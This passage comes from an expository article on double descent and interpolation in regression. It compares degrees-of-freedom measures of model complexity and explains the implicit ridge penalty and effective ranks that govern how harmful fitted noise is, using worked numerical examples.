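Part of the disagreement concerns the training points. As p grows without limit, the weights at any new input shrink to zero, so the fit predicts zero everywhere except at the training points, where it still reproduces the labels. The effective-parameter measure is computed only at new inputs, so it falls to 0. The other two depend on the gap between training and test error. On pure noise, this fit has a training error of 0 and a test error of σ², and that gap produces the values of 50 and 38. A rule that predicts zero at the training points as well has the same test error but scores 0 on all three scales. The difference between the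 two predictors matters to an analyst who uses training error to judge a model, but not to one who cares only about new cases.

The conversion from optimism to parameters accounts for the rest. For fixed-X error, each extra least-squares feature adds the same 2σ²/n to the optimism. For random-X error, the amount each feature adds rises steeply as p approaches n. Luan and colleagues apply the constant fixed-X rate to random-X optimism, so least squares with 90 features scores 545. The matching equation corrects for the rising rate, so only the intrinsic version assigns p to least squares with p features, by construction. When the optimism is small relative to σ², the two conversions nearly agree.

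The two scores are both 101 at p = 200 by coincidence, because p is close to 2n + 1, where V = 1 and n(1 + V)/2 equals nV. In large samples, the predictive degrees of freedom also drop below Efron's n at roughly p = 2n + 1.

All three are acceptable definitions, but they suit different purposes. The most direct measure of how much fitted noise harms new predictions is nV, because dividing it by n gives the noise error in units of σ². Its values for least squares on 50 features and interpolation with 200 are nearly equal, at 102 and 101, as are the noise errors. The matching equation is better for a scale on which 50 means "like a regression with 50 parameters".

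The emergent and intrinsic degrees of freedom can move in opposite directions as features are added. With a signal strength of r² = 4σ², the emergent degrees of freedom rise from 76 at p = 200 to 79 at p = 1,000, while the intrinsic ones fall from 58 to 41. The emergent value rises because the extra features increase the signal error by more than they reduce the noise error. Accordingly, Patil and colleagues prove only that the emergent value peaks at p = n, whereas they prove that the intrinsic value of the minimum-norm fit falls as p/n rises beyond p = n, in the large-sample limit.

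### Two complexity axes under one parameter count

*A U-turn on Double Descent* revisits the non-neural examples of Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, again with 10,000 handwritten digits for training. A regression tree divides the inputs into leaves and predicts the average label in each leaf. The horizontal axis of the original plot shows the number of leaves at first and the number of averaged trees later, because a single tree cannot have more than n leaves.

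Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, the test error either followed the usual U-shaped curve as the number of leaves increased, or fell and levelled off. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only reduced the error. A peak followed by a second descent appeared only when they joined the two curves, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

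They found the same pattern for gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the remaining errors. The original experiment increased the number of boosting rounds until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several independently boosted models. The second descent again began where the experiment switched from adding rounds to averaging models.

Adding parameters to a linear regression has a different effect once p exceeds n, although there appears to be only one way of adding them. The minimum-norm coefficients are then a linear combination of the n training rows, so the fit is identical to ordinary least squares on n new features. These features are each case's coordinates along the uncentred principal components of the training inputs, which are n perpendicular directions that span the same subspace as the rows. Raising p further changes only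 these directions, and the number of fitted coordinates stays at n.

This suggests treating the number of principal components in the regression separately from the number of excess random features, which serve only to improve those components. Along the usual double descent curve, the number of components rises to 10,000 before any excess features are added. Test error followed a U-shaped curve as components were added with the number of excess features fixed, and it fell as excess features were added with the number of components fixed. Alternating between adding components and adding excess features produced several peaks, some of them at more than n features. It also produced second descents in models with fewer than n components, which never interpolate.

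This is good evidence that the peak comes from following a particular path through a two-dimensional set of models. The peak at p = n is still real for someone who adds features and takes the minimum-norm fit, because that rule always uses all n components and so follows this path.

The paper then replaces the raw parameter count with the effective number of parameters. In the random-feature regressions, this number stays at n on the training inputs once p reaches n, but on the test inputs it rises steeply towards the threshold and falls beyond it. Plotting test error against the test-input measure folded the points from the second descent back over the first part of the curve, and each example showed ordinary U shapes. Adding further trees or excess features lowered both the error and the measure.

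Luan and colleagues carried out a similar exercise with 20 training cases and up to 100 independent features, adding those with the largest coefficients first. They plotted the errors against their predictive degrees of freedom and got two U-shaped curves over a similar range, one for least-squares fits and one for minimum-norm fits. They prefer to treat these as two procedures, each with its own bias-variance trade-off. Two models on opposite sides of the threshold can therefore have the same predictive degrees of freedom but different errors.

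They also prove that, beyond the threshold, adding a feature never raises their measure if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For correlated features, they simulated 10,000 random correlation matrices, and the measure failed to fall in only 1.6% of the steps from n = 20 to 100 features.

Patil and colleagues used 100 training cases and between 1 and 300 features, with neighbouring features mildly correlated. The target was a linear function of all 300 features plus a quadratic term that no linear model can fit. They added features in descending order of their linear coefficients. Averaged over 500 simulated datasets, the random-X error showed double descent, and the best model interpolated the training data. Efron's degrees of freedom rose to 100 and stayed there. The intrinsic degrees of freedom rose up to the interpolation threshold and then declined, and by this measure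 the best model had fairly low complexity.

On a linear problem with 200 cases and 100 features, ridge regression with the best penalty predicted better than nearest neighbours with the best k, but had far more emergent degrees of freedom. Comparing emergent degrees of freedom is therefore not a reliable way to choose between methods.

### Estimating the measures

For linear procedures, the effective-parameter measure is the easiest to compute, because it requires only the weights and a sample of unlabeled new inputs. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest using it to choose among models with zero training error. In their one trial, on settings for gradient boosting, they found a good model this way, but they call the evidence anecdotal.

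Luan and colleagues use their predictive degrees of freedom to estimate prediction error. For least squares with a linear target and Gaussian features, they add 2σ̂²/n times this measure to the training error, where σ̂² is the estimated noise variance. This criterion tends to select smaller models than Mallows's C_p because it accounts for the extra uncertainty at new inputs. Their more general estimator, which also covers interpolators, adjusts the error from leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each case with a model fitted to the others. Near p = n, this estimator varies so much that it can be negative, and they had to add a correction.

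To estimate the emergent degrees of freedom, Patil and colleagues estimate the random-X error by cross-validation, subtract the training error, divide by an estimate of σ² and solve the matching equation. For the intrinsic version, they replace the labels with simulated noise and refit. The procedure works for any predictor, linear or not. The main difficulty is estimating σ², because an interpolator has no residuals to estimate it from. Patil and colleagues suggest using the prediction error of the best available model instead. That error normally exceeds σ², which makes the estimated emergent degrees of freedom too low.

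A neural network has no fixed weights w, but Efron's measure can still be estimated by changing labels and refitting. When the noise is Gaussian, the covariance formula equals the expected sum of the derivatives of each ŷ_i with respect to its own label y_i. Ye's generalized degrees of freedom are based on the same sensitivity. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) adapt them to small networks that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Such labels cannot change by a small amount, so Zhou and Landsittel flip a few at a time and refit the network, until every label has been flipped once. After many rounds, they regress each case's fitted value on its label and add up the n slopes.

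They compare this with a count based on cross-validation, the training log-likelihood minus the cross-validated log-likelihood. The two counts agreed only when the network described the data adequately. Otherwise, the cross-validated count became unstable, while the count from flipped labels remained well defined. But the flipped-label count is still a fixed-X measure. A network that reproduced every label, flipped or not, would have a slope of 1 for each case and a total of n, so the method cannot distinguish good interpolating networks from bad ones.

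### Explanation or restatement

Allerbo and Schön raise a more basic objection in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. They argue that the random-X measures are practically defined by the generalisation error, so a plot of error against them could never show double descent. They prove that when the labels are pure noise, the expected test error of a linear procedure is σ²(1 + m/n), where m is the effective-parameter measure. In that case, m is the excess test error multiplied by n/σ².

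The objection seems decisive against the emergent degrees of freedom. An interpolator has no training error, so its random-X optimism equals its test error, and the matching equation converts that error into d through a fixed increasing function. Among interpolators fitted to the same problem, test error must therefore rise with emergent degrees of freedom, whatever the data, so a plot of one against the other cannot explain why one interpolator predicts better than another.

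The intrinsic version has a partial reply. For a linear procedure it depends only on the inputs and the fitting rule, and not on the labels, the target or even σ². An analyst could calculate it before collecting a single label. The same is true of nV and of the predictive degrees of freedom. What they capture is the noise error alone:

excess risk = σ²(nV)/n + signal error.

The noise error is a straight line through the origin when plotted against nV, so the rising arm of the folded U is there by construction, but the falling arm depends on the target. Suppose n = 100 and r² = 4σ². As p grows from 110 to 200, then to 1,000, and finally without limit, the effective parameters fall from 1,111 to 101, 11 and 0, while the excess risk goes from 11.5σ² to 3.01σ², 3.71σ² and 4σ². Plotted against effective parameters, the excess risk is a U with its minimum near 101. If r² = σ² instead, the risk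 is lowest at zero effective parameters and there is no U. The measures are identical in the two cases, so the analyst can't use them to predict which curve to expect.

Allerbo and Schön propose a measure that avoids the circularity because it depends only on the features, not on the fit. It is 1 minus the average squared cosine of the angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs. If all inputs have the same feature vector, the model can only produce a constant and the score is 0. If the vectors are nearly perpendicular, the prediction at one input hardly constrains the prediction at another, and the score is close to 1. For models whose features change during training, such as neural networks, they use the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters as features and average the score over training, giving most weight to the steps that reduce the loss most.

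When Allerbo and Schön repeated the double descent experiments, this score rose with the number of random Fourier features and with the size of a random forest, and the second descent remained. For neural networks and gradient boosting, the largest models were less complex by this score, and the double descent disappeared. Whether double descent appears therefore depends on the complexity measure on the horizontal axis. Allerbo and Schön measure what a model could represent, while the other paper's degrees of freedom measure how a fit responds to noise.

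Their score is independent of the error, but this also means it reveals little about interpolation. For p independent Gaussian features of equal variance, the average squared cosine is 1/p, so the score is 1 − 1/p. This does not depend on n, so the score rises smoothly from 0.980 at p = 50 to 0.991 at p = 110 and 0.999 at p = 1,000, with no peak near p = n. Between p = 110 and p = 1,000, the noise error falls a hundredfold. The score also does not depend on the ridge penalty, which changes the fit but not the features.

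The label-free measures are most useful for separating out the error due to fitted noise and putting it on a familiar scale. They don't explain why V is small for one interpolator and large for another. When the variances are unequal, explaining this requires working out V from the eigenvalues.

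## Effective dimension and the penalty hidden in interpolation

Ridge regression limits the noise error by adding δ to every eigenvalue of XXᵀ before inverting it. Many low-variance features together change XXᵀ in nearly the same way. Minimum-norm interpolation can therefore behave like ridge regression at new inputs even though it has no explicit penalty, and the spectrum determines the strength of this hidden penalty.

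### Tiny columns as a ridge penalty

Take a design X₀ with n rows and append m columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance δ/m. Let Z be the block of new columns, so that the enlarged design has XXᵀ = X₀X₀ᵀ + ZZᵀ. Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of m squares that average δ/m, so it is close to δ. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of m products with random signs, which has mean zero and standard deviation δ/√m. When m is much larger than n, ZZᵀ is close to δI, and the minimum-norm fit gives the original features the coefficients

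X₀ᵀ(X₀X₀ᵀ + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ X₀ᵀ(X₀X₀ᵀ + δI)⁻¹y.

These are the ridge coefficients with penalty δ. The enlarged model still reproduces every training label because the tiny columns fit the ridge residuals exactly. In a new case, the tiny columns' values are unrelated to their training values, and their contributions nearly cancel.

Suppose there is one training case, with a single feature equal to 1 and a label of 2. Least squares gives the coefficient 2, and ridge regression with δ = 1 gives 1. If we append 1,000 columns whose entries are √0.001 or −√0.001, chosen by coin flips, their squares add up to 1. Then XXᵀ = 2, and the minimum-norm fit gives the original feature a coefficient of exactly 1, the same as ridge regression. The added columns contribute the remaining 1 to the fitted value, so it matches the label. For a new case with the same original feature and new coin flips, the added columns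 contribute a sum of 1,000 terms of ±0.001, which is typically about 0.03 in size. The interpolator therefore predicts roughly 1, as ridge regression does.

The tiny columns fail to imitate a ridge penalty when there are too few of them. For large n and m, the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ range from δ(1 − √(n/m))² to δ(1 + √(n/m))². With n = 100 and δ = 10, they lie between 8.1 and 12.1 for m = 10,000, but between almost 0 and 40 for m = 100. The total variance is the same, but with m = 100 some eigenvalues are too small to limit the effect of the noise.

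In real data, the low end of the spectrum plays the role of the appended tiny columns. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, build their proof on this observation. They split the spectrum after some number of strong directions and assume that the remaining directions contribute approximately their total variance times the identity to XXᵀ. This lets them replace the tail with an extra ridge penalty. The part of the target that lies in the tail then acts like additional label noise.

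### One equation for κ

Most spectra have no obvious point at which the tail begins, so a general theory has to treat all directions alike. The key quantity is the fraction of each direction that the training rows capture. This fraction is n/p on average when the variances are equal, but when they differ it must be larger in directions where the data vary more.

Use the eigenvectors of the covariance as coordinates, and write column i of X as √λ_i z_i, where the n entries of z_i are independent with variance 1. The captured fraction of direction i is the i-th diagonal entry of Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X, the projection onto the span of the training rows. Let K_i be the matrix XXᵀ without the contribution of direction i, so that XXᵀ = K_i + λ_i z_i z_iᵀ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, turns the captured fraction into

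λ_i g_i/(1 + λ_i g_i), where g_i = z_iᵀK_i⁻¹z_i.

The list z_i is independent of K_i, so for large n the number g_i is close to the trace of K_i⁻¹. Removing one direction out of many hardly changes this trace, so every g_i is close to tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹). Writing κ for the reciprocal of that trace gives

captured fraction of direction i ≈ λ_i/(λ_i + κ).

The n training rows span n dimensions, so the captured fractions must add up to n. This fixes κ from the spectrum alone. With an explicit penalty δ, the same argument applies to XXᵀ + δI, and the fractions add up to n − δ/κ instead. The general equation is

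n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ,

with δ = 0 for interpolation. The right side falls steadily as κ grows, so for p > n there is exactly one solution.

The number κ is the effective ridge. With unlimited data and a penalty of κ‖θ‖², ridge regression would keep exactly the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of each true coefficient. Interpolation with n cases keeps the same fraction on average. It recovers coefficients almost completely in directions with variance far above κ, and hardly at all in directions with variance far below it. Bach calls this extra regularisation "self-induced". It is also present in ordinary ridge regression, where κ is always at least δ/n, the nominal penalty per case.

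Bach shows that without an explicit penalty, κ is at most the total variance divided by n, multiplied by 1 − n/p. It reaches this bound when all variances are equal. If p is smaller than n, κ is close to δ/(n − p) for small δ and goes to zero as δ does, so least squares below the interpolation threshold has no hidden penalty.

### From κ to the two errors

The sum of the captured fractions is df₁(κ), the ridge degrees of freedom with population eigenvalues in place of the training ones. For an interpolator it always equals n. The sum of their squares is more informative:

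df₂(κ) = Σ (λ_i/(λ_i + κ))².

This effective dimension determines the noise error, and together with κ and the true coefficients θ_i it also determines the signal error:

- noise error = σ² df₂/(n − df₂);
- signal error = κ² Σ λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ)², divided by 1 − df₂/n.

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derive the noise error in a few lines. For ridge regression, it is exactly σ² times the derivative of tr[δΣ(XᵀX + δI)⁻¹] with respect to δ. The diagonal entries of δ(XᵀX + δI)⁻¹ are the fractions that the fit does not capture, approximately κ/(λ_i + κ), so the trace is close to κ df₁(κ). This product grows with κ at the rate df₂. The equation for κ can be written as δ = nκ − κ df₁(κ), so δ grows with κ at the rate n − df₂. Dividing the first rate by the second gives df₂/(n − df₂), and letting δ go to zero gives the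 result for interpolation.

A simpler problem with the same excess risk explains both formulas. Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, consider an analyst who observes the signal in each direction separately, with noise variance ω²/n, and applies a ridge penalty of κ. The signal error is then A = κ² Σ λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ)², and the noise error is ω² df₂/n. To match the original regression, ω² must equal σ² plus the excess risk R itself. This gives

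R = A + (σ² + R) df₂/n,

and solving for R gives the sum of the two errors listed above. Errors in some directions act as noise in the others, and the factor 1/(1 − df₂/n) measures how much this feedback amplifies them.

The feedback grows without bound as df₂ approaches n, as happens at the peak of double descent. An interpolator's captured fractions always add up to n, so df₂, the sum of their squares, depends on how they are distributed. If n directions each had a captured fraction of 1, df₂ would equal n and the noise error would be infinite. If the same total is spread in very small fractions over a very large number of directions, df₂ is close to zero. Bach therefore concludes that an interpolator's noise error can vanish only if df₂ is much smaller than df₁.

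Setting every λ_i to 1 lets us check these results against the exact Gaussian formulas. The equation n = p/(1 + κ) then gives κ = p/n − 1, so df₂ = n²/p, the noise error is σ²n/(p − n), and the signal error is r²(1 − n/p), where r² is the squared length of θ*. The signal error matches the exact formula. The noise error has p − n where the exact formula has p − n − 1, because the derivation ignores terms that are negligible in large samples. At n = 100 and p = 110, the noise error is therefore 10.0σ² instead of 11.1σ². At p = 1,000, the difference is about 0.1%.

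### Two tails with the same total variance

Two designs each have n = 100 training cases, ten strong directions of variance 1, and a tail with a total variance of 10. The long-tail design spreads this total over 10,000 directions of variance 0.001, while the short-tail design spreads it over 100 directions of variance 0.1.

For the long tail, the equation for κ is

100 = 10/(1 + κ) + 10/(0.001 + κ),

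and its solution is κ = 0.109. Replacing 0.001 by 0.1 gives the equation for the short tail, with the solution κ = 0.011. The table shows what follows, with signal errors for a target that depends only on the strong directions.

| | Long tail | Short tail |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters p | 10,010 | 110 |
| Effective ridge κ | 0.109 | 0.011 |
| Captured fraction, each strong direction | 0.90 | 0.99 |
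| Captured fraction, each tail direction | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| df₁ | 100 | 100 |
| df₂ | 9.0 | 91 |
| Noise error ÷ σ² | 0.098 | 10.1 |
| Signal error ÷ variance of the target | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The long-tail model has 91 times as many parameters as the short-tail model but about a hundredth of its noise error. In both designs, the tail accounts for about 90 of the 100 captured dimensions. The long tail spreads them over so many directions that it contributes only 0.8 to df₂, compared with 81 for the short tail.

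The long tail of weak features has almost the same effect as an explicit penalty. Ridge regression on the ten strong features alone, with δ = 10, has a noise error of 0.088σ², and using the 10,000 weak features in place of the penalty raises this by only about 0.01σ². Ordinary least squares on the ten strong features has a noise error of 0.112σ², so here noise harms an interpolator with 10,010 parameters less than it harms a regression with ten. But the interpolator also shrinks the strong coefficients by about a tenth, which makes its signal error larger.

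An explicit penalty can repair the short-tail model. Setting δ = 10 raises κ to 0.18 and lowers df₂ to 20, so the noise error falls from 10.1σ² to 0.25σ². The parameter count is 110 before and after. By contrast, the penalty in the long tail is part of the data, and an analyst who finds it too strong cannot remove it by setting δ to zero. (Negative values of δ are sometimes an option.)

A long tail helps only if the target does not depend on it. If the whole signal lay in the tail, the signal error would be 11% of the target's variance for the short tail and 108% for the long one, which is worse than predicting zero.

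### How far the formulas hold

The derivation of κ assumed that the features are independent, n is large and g_i is nearly the same for every direction. Bach proves under similar assumptions that the ratio of the true errors to those predicted by the formulas tends to 1. The features must be independent after rotation and rescaling, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Both n and p must go to infinity in a fixed ratio, and the eigenvalues must stay between two positive limits. Kernels violate the last condition because their eigenvalues fall towards zero, but Bach's simulations match the formulas for such spectra too. Atanasov and colleagues work in the same limit with Gaussian data. They warn that it is unclear whether the penalty can safely go to zero with infinitely many features, and they point to low-dimensional problems where the theory fails.

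Assuming a fixed ratio of p to n is awkward when there is only one dataset. Cheng and Montanari ask whether a problem with n = 1,000 and p = 50 belongs to a theory in which p stays constant, one in which p grows in proportion to n, or neither. Their theorems apply to any p, including infinity, so this question doesn't need an answer. The theorems also bound the relative error of the formulas, which keeps the results useful when the excess risk is close to zero. They require the true coefficients to decline fast enough along the spectrum, a condition that Cheng and Montanari regard as an artefact of the proof.

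Cheng and Montanari's guarantees are much weaker for interpolation than for ridge regression. When p is proportional to n and the penalty is positive, the relative error of their formulas shrinks roughly like 1/n for the noise error and 1/√n for the signal error. At zero penalty, the proven rates are n^(−1/14) and n^(−1/28). For n = 1,000 these are 0.61 and 0.78, before multiplication by an unknown constant, so the theorem gives no practical assurance at that sample size. Cheng and Montanari do not expect these exponents to be the best possible. In their simulations of interpolation with Gaussian features, the formulas were accurate even in cases the theorems don't cover.

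The features of a kernel are not independent, since knowing x, for example, also determines x². Misiakiewicz and Saeed therefore drop independence and require only that certain quadratic expressions in the strong features stay close to their averages, and that the tail contributes nearly a multiple of the identity. The target can be almost any function with finite variance. They verify these conditions for inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs. The relative error is then at most of order d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, including for interpolation.

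Misiakiewicz and Saeed also compared the formulas with simulations of kernel interpolation using 2 to 20,000 training cases, averaged over 50 repetitions. On a sphere in 24 dimensions, the formulas reproduced learning curves with several peaks. For images of handwritten digits, they estimated the spectrum and the target's coefficients from 25,000 images, and the resulting curves matched the measured errors for three kernels. The second test is more persuasive for practical purposes, since nobody has shown that images satisfy the assumptions. It doesn't show that the formulas work for every kernel, though, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not settle near a predictable value at any sample size.

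All of these theorems describe typical training sets, so the three-humped features of Chen and colleagues do not contradict them.

### Estimating κ and the test error from the training data

Solving the equation for κ requires the population spectrum, which an analyst rarely knows. But the derivation started from a quantity that the training inputs supply directly:

κ ≈ 1/tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹).

For equal-variance Gaussian features, the trace averages n/(p − n − 1), so the estimate is close to the correct value, p/n − 1. With an explicit penalty, XXᵀ + δI replaces XXᵀ.

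The test error can be estimated in a similar way, even though an interpolator has no training error to start from. For minimum-norm interpolation, leave-one-out cross-validation does not require n separate fits. Let a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y be the list of n numbers that defines the fit. The error in predicting case i when it is left out is a_i divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Generalised cross-validation replaces each of these diagonal entries by their average, which is 1/(nκ). The mean squared error then becomes

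GCV = n yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y / (tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹))² = nκ²‖a‖².

For ridge regression, the same estimate is usually written as the training error divided by (1 − df/n)², where df is Efron's measure. At interpolation this becomes 0/0, but the factors of δ² in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving the formula above.

GCV estimates the full test error, including the unavoidable label noise σ². If the labels are pure noise and there are 200 equal-variance features for 100 cases, the training error is zero, but GCV averages about 2σ². Half of this comes from noise in the new label and half from fitting noise in the training labels.

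The pure-noise case also gives an estimate of V, the noise error in units of σ², from the training inputs alone. When y is noise, the average of yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²y is σ² tr((XXᵀ)⁻²), and the test error is σ²(1 + V). Substituting these into the GCV formula gives

V ≈ n tr((XXᵀ)⁻²)/(tr((XXᵀ)⁻¹))² − 1.

If s_1, ..., s_n are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, the right side is the variance of the 1/s_i divided by the square of their mean. It is zero if XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and large if a few eigenvalues are close to zero. In the long-tail design, XXᵀ has about ten eigenvalues near 110 and ninety near 10, which gives V ≈ 0.09. The spread among the ninety accounts for most of the remaining 0.008. The complexity measures in the previous section that depend on V can therefore be computed without new inputs or an estimate of the spectrum.

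Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under their assumptions, the ratio of GCV to the true test error is close to 1 for all penalties in a range that starts at zero. An analyst can therefore use one formula to compare interpolation with every ridge fit and choose the best penalty. They tested this with 300, 1,000 and 5,000 cases by plotting the estimates from 20 separate samples against the theoretical curve for penalties between 0.001 and 1,000. The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, which is often untrue of data collected over time.

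### The number of random features

Gaussian random features, as noted earlier, predict on average almost like the full kernel with a larger ridge penalty. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* derives an equation for this penalty by keeping the training data fixed and averaging over the draw of the features. Let d_1, ..., d_n be the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. For p features and a nominal penalty δ, the larger penalty δ̃ solves

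δ̃ = δ + (δ̃/p) Σ d_i/(d_i + δ̃).

The two predictions differ by at most a constant divided by p. Dividing the equation by δ̃/p gives

p = Σ d_i/(d_i + δ̃) + pδ/δ̃,

which has the same form as the equation for κ, with the number of features in place of the number of cases. A limited number of features thus creates a second effective ridge.

Suppose n = 100, all the d_i equal 1 and δ = 0.1. The effective penalty δ̃ is 0.37 with 100 features, 0.17 with 200, 0.110 with 1,000 and 0.101 with 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 features raises the nominal complexity tenfold but barely changes the average prediction. An analyst who wants an effective penalty of 0.1 from 200 features would set δ to about 0.055.

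At zero penalty, δ̃ stays positive below the interpolation threshold, where there are fewer features than cases. In the same example, 50 features without any penalty behave on average like the full kernel with a penalty of 1. With at least as many features as cases, δ̃ is zero and the average prediction exactly equals that of kernel interpolation. The number of features then affects only how much the prediction from a single draw differs from this average.

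Bach calculates the cost of that variation for a closely related model, in which the analyst fits m random projections of the original features and m exceeds n. The noise error is

σ² df₂/(n − df₂) + σ² n/(m − n),

where κ and df₂ come from the original spectrum. The signal error also gains a term, κ Σ λ_iθ_i²/(λ_i + κ) multiplied by n/(m − n). The parameter count m appears nowhere else. Near m = n the extra terms produce the peak of double descent, and for large m they disappear. For the long-tail design with n = 100, the noise error is 10.1σ² with 110 projections, 1.1σ² with 200, 0.20σ² with 1,100 and 0.11σ² with 10,100. The limit is 0.098σ².

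A shortage of training cases can act as a useful penalty when one model is trained on another's predictions. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) fit a "teacher" by minimum-norm regression on noisy labels, then fit a "student" of the same kind to the teacher's predictions on new inputs. Neither model has an explicit penalty, but the student can predict better than the teacher if the number of new inputs is in an intermediate range. With too few, the student misses the signal, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise.

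How many random features are enough depends on the full kernel's error as well as on n. In the long-tail design, keeping the extra noise error below a tenth of the kernel's own noise error takes about 10,000 projections, or a hundred times n. Atanasov and colleagues find a similar effect in random-feature models as the number of training cases grows but stays well below the number of features. The error from the random draw of the features can then limit performance long before the model nears the interpolation threshold.

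## Effective ranks and the conditions for harmless interpolation

Fitted noise added 0.098σ² to the excess risk with 10,000 weak directions in the tail and 10.1σ² with 100. Computing those figures required an equation for κ that must be solved again for each spectrum and each n. Bartlett and colleagues use two ratios of eigenvalue sums instead. Their theorem determines the noise error only up to a constant factor, but it holds for every spectrum and shows which spectra let the noise error go to zero.

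### Two ways of counting the tail

Remove the k largest eigenvalues and let T_k be the sum of the rest. The two effective ranks of this tail are

r_k = T_k/λ_{k+1} and R_k = T_k²/Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

The effective rank r_k is the tail's total variance divided by its largest eigenvalue. R_k is the number of equal eigenvalues that would have the same sum and the same sum of squares as the tail. When the tail's eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks equal the number of directions in the tail, so 10,000 directions of variance 0.001 give r_k = R_k = 10,000.

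Adding one direction of variance 0.1 makes this tail uneven. The total variance rises from 10 to 10.1, but the largest eigenvalue is now 0.1, so r_k drops from 10,000 to 101. The sum of squares doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, so R_k drops from 10,000 to about 5,100. Bartlett and colleagues prove that R_k always lies between r_k and r_k².

Ordinary matrix rank counts every nonzero eigenvalue, however small. A million extra directions of variance 10⁻¹² would raise the rank of the flat tail by a million but leave r_k and R_k almost unchanged. The effective dimension df₂ also discounts weak directions, but it depends on n through κ, whereas r_k and R_k depend only on the spectrum. When the tail is long, κ is close to T_k/n and each tail direction adds about (λ_i/κ)² to df₂, so the whole tail adds about n²/R_k. The k strong directions add nearly 1 each. For the long-tail design with n = 100, this approximation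 gives df₂ ≈ 10 + 1 = 11, compared with the 9.0 found earlier.

### The theorem

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the features become independent after rotation and rescaling, and that they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their extremes are no more frequent than a Gaussian's. They prove that:

- if k* is more than a certain fraction of n, or no k qualifies, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ²;
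- otherwise, the noise error is between two constant multiples of σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The constants depend on how heavy the features' tails are, but not on n, p or the spectrum.

The signal error has a separate bound of ‖θ*‖²λ_1 times the larger of √(r_0/n) and r_0/n, up to a constant and a term for the confidence level. Here r_0 is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, λ_1. Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of spectra benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r_0/n all go to zero as n grows. The tail must contain many directions of similar size to keep n/R_{k*} small, yet the total variance must stay small compared with nλ_1 to keep r_0/n small.

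### Why the noise does little harm

The proof splits the matrix XXᵀ into one contribution from each direction, λ_i z_i z_iᵀ, where z_i again lists the n standardised values of direction i. The tail matrix is the sum of the contributions from directions after k, and its expected value is T_k times the identity matrix. A single direction's contribution has one nonzero eigenvalue, λ_i‖z_i‖², which is about nλ_i. If nλ_{k+1} is larger than T_k, direction k + 1 alone gives the tail matrix an eigenvalue larger than T_k. The theorem compares r_k with n because no tail direction is large enough to do this when r_k is at least bn. Bartlett and colleagues show that all n eigenvalues of the tail matrix are then within a constant factor of T_k, except with a probability that is exponentially small in n.

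In units of σ², direction i contributes

λ_i² z_iᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²z_i = λ_i² z_iᵀK_i⁻²z_i/(1 + λ_i z_iᵀK_i⁻¹z_i)²

to the noise error, where K_i is XXᵀ without direction i. For a strong direction, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and λ_i cancels. If K_i were exactly T_k times the identity, the remaining fraction would be 1/‖z_i‖², or about 1/n. The other strong directions can disturb at most k of the n eigenvalues of K_i, so when k is a small fraction of n the estimate survives up to a constant. The k* strong directions together contribute about k*/n, as they would in ordinary least squares on k* features.

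For a tail direction i, the left-hand expression is easier to use. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ are all at least about T_k, so direction i contributes at most about nλ_i²/T_k². Summing over the tail gives a bound of about n/R_k, which is small when the noise is spread over many more than n weak directions.

Comparing the two contributions determines k*. A direction adds 1/n if it counts as strong and nλ_i²/T_k² if it counts as part of the tail. These are equal when λ_i = T_k/n, which is also where r_k passes n. Bartlett and colleagues show that whenever r_k is below bn, the noise error is at least a constant times (k + 1)/n. The noise error therefore cannot be small if r_k stays below bn for every k up to a fixed fraction of n.

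### Ten strong directions and a flat tail

Suppose there are n = 100 cases, ten strong directions of variance 1, and a flat tail with a total variance of 10. For k < 10, at least one strong direction remains, so r_k is at most 20, far below n. At k = 10, only the tail remains, and r_k equals the number of tail directions. The table compares the noise error calculated from κ and df₂ with the theorem's expression when its constants are set to 1.

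| Tail directions | r₁₀/n | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | Noise error ÷ σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | no k qualifies | 10.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.60 (if b ≤ 2) | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.098 |

The expression is accurate for the two longest tails. With 100 tail directions, r₁₀ is exactly n, and removing more directions only lowers it, so no k meets a threshold above n. Using k = 10 anyway would give 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, about a ninth of the actual value. The theorem guarantees only that the noise error is at least some constant times σ², which is true but does not show that the error is ten times σ².

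The theorem doesn't specify its constants. The design with 200 directions passes if b is 2 but fails if b is 3, so an analyst with one dataset and an r_k of two or three times n can't tell from the theorem whether interpolation is safe. The theorem is most useful for spectra where r_k jumps from well below n to well above it.

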